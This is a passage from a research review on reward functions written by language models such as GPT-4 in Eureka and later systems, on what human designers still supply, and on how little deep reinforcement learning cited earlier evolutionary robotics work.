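### Rewards written by language models

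Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced random changes to a program with suggestions from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the robot's measurable quantities.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
3. A reinforcement learner trains with each of them, and a task score F measures the results.
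4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each term changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Each search runs the cycle five times, which in evolutionary terms means five generations with a population of 16 and a single parent. The group repeated the search five times for each task, so it could test up to 400 rewards per task. The record of separate terms matters because F alone does not show why a reward failed. Without this record, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

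Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because they also write that Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it chose among hundreds of rewards by F, which was also used in the final test. The human rewards also had an advantage, since the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit them.

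Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about these tasks, because the benchmarks were new. This is less convincing for the walking tasks, because Reda and colleagues were using simulated ants and humanoids in 2020, before the training data ended in 2021.

Later systems keep the two loops and change how the language model searches. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the attempts as a tree and prompts the model to combine good terms from several rewards, much as crossover does. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation with mutation, crossover and fresh random candidates. It starts from a template with a success bonus, a collision penalty and a term for distance to the goal, which would count as tailored in the 2009 survey's classification. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an AI agent decides how many rewards to try in each round and starts from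 a reward that is zero everywhere.

Language models can also help evolution directly. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) describes a language model that writes candidate controllers for a robot that has to pick up and place cubes. The controllers are behaviour trees, which are branching plans of actions, and genetic programming then improves them. The language model does not write the fitness function, which comes unchanged from earlier research and scores how simple a tree is and how well it completes the task.

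### What the designer still supplies

People still supply much of the knowledge behind the reward in Eureka, although nobody writes it by hand. The simulator's code contains the quantities that its programmers thought useful, such as the positions of a hand's fingertips. The prompt includes advice on reward design, such as rescaling a term that is much larger than the others. The simulator also fixes the robot's body, its starting positions and the rules for ending a trial.

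Ma and colleagues found that when Eureka started from human-written rewards, it improved them whether they were good or bad. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. If so, Eureka automates the choice of formulas and weights, which is a large part of designing many of the functions in the 2009 survey. The designer still chooses the goal.

For the ant and the humanoid, F is the distance the robot gains. This would be an aggregate function in the survey's classification, and it has the familiar weakness of ignoring how the robot moves. When Ma and colleagues replaced F with a person's written comments on the humanoid's running, the robot ran a little more slowly and more stably, and most of 20 people preferred its gait. The comments served the same purpose as energy and stability terms in a fitness function, but nobody had to choose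 a weight.

F can also cause the bootstrap problem in the outer loop. If all 16 rewards produce robots that never succeed, F gives each reward zero and the program has no basis for choosing a parent. The prompt then instructs GPT-4 to rewrite the reward completely. If a reward trains a robot to exploit an error in the simulated physics, a distance score will probably rank that reward highly, as it did Sims's twitching swimmers.

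In *Beyond Scripted Search*, the agent may write any reward, but a supplied file fixes what the reward can measure, how trials start and end, and what counts as success. By the survey's standard, such a system could count as using very little designer knowledge, because the only human part of the score is the success criterion. The rest of the knowledge is now in the simulator, the prompt and the language model's training data, where it is harder to measure than in a formula.

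### Did the two fields learn from each other?

The reference lists suggest that researchers in deep reinforcement learning mostly ran into these problems independently. Judging by their titles, none of the works cited in the four papers by Heess, Reda, Booth and Ma is about evolutionary robotics. For training in stages, Heess and colleagues cite machine-learning papers from 2009 and 2012, although Harvey's group had published its staged experiment in 1994. Reinforcement learning also had its own early examples of these problems, such as the bicycle that rode in circles in 1998. The researchers may have known of the earlier work in evolutionary robotics without citing it.

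The work on evolved rewards is an exception. Niekum cites a 1991 study by Ackley and Littman from the artificial-life literature. He also cites Uchibe and Doya's 2008 work on finding rewards by embodied evolution, a method from evolutionary robotics in which robots evolve while they operate. Barto and colleagues cite Uchibe and Doya too, and explain their own framework in terms of an animal's reproductive success. Booth and Ma both cite *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), which gives these experiments a limited connection to Eureka. The idea of evolving a reward against a fitness function carried over, but those citations do not include the older field's findings about how to write the fitness function.
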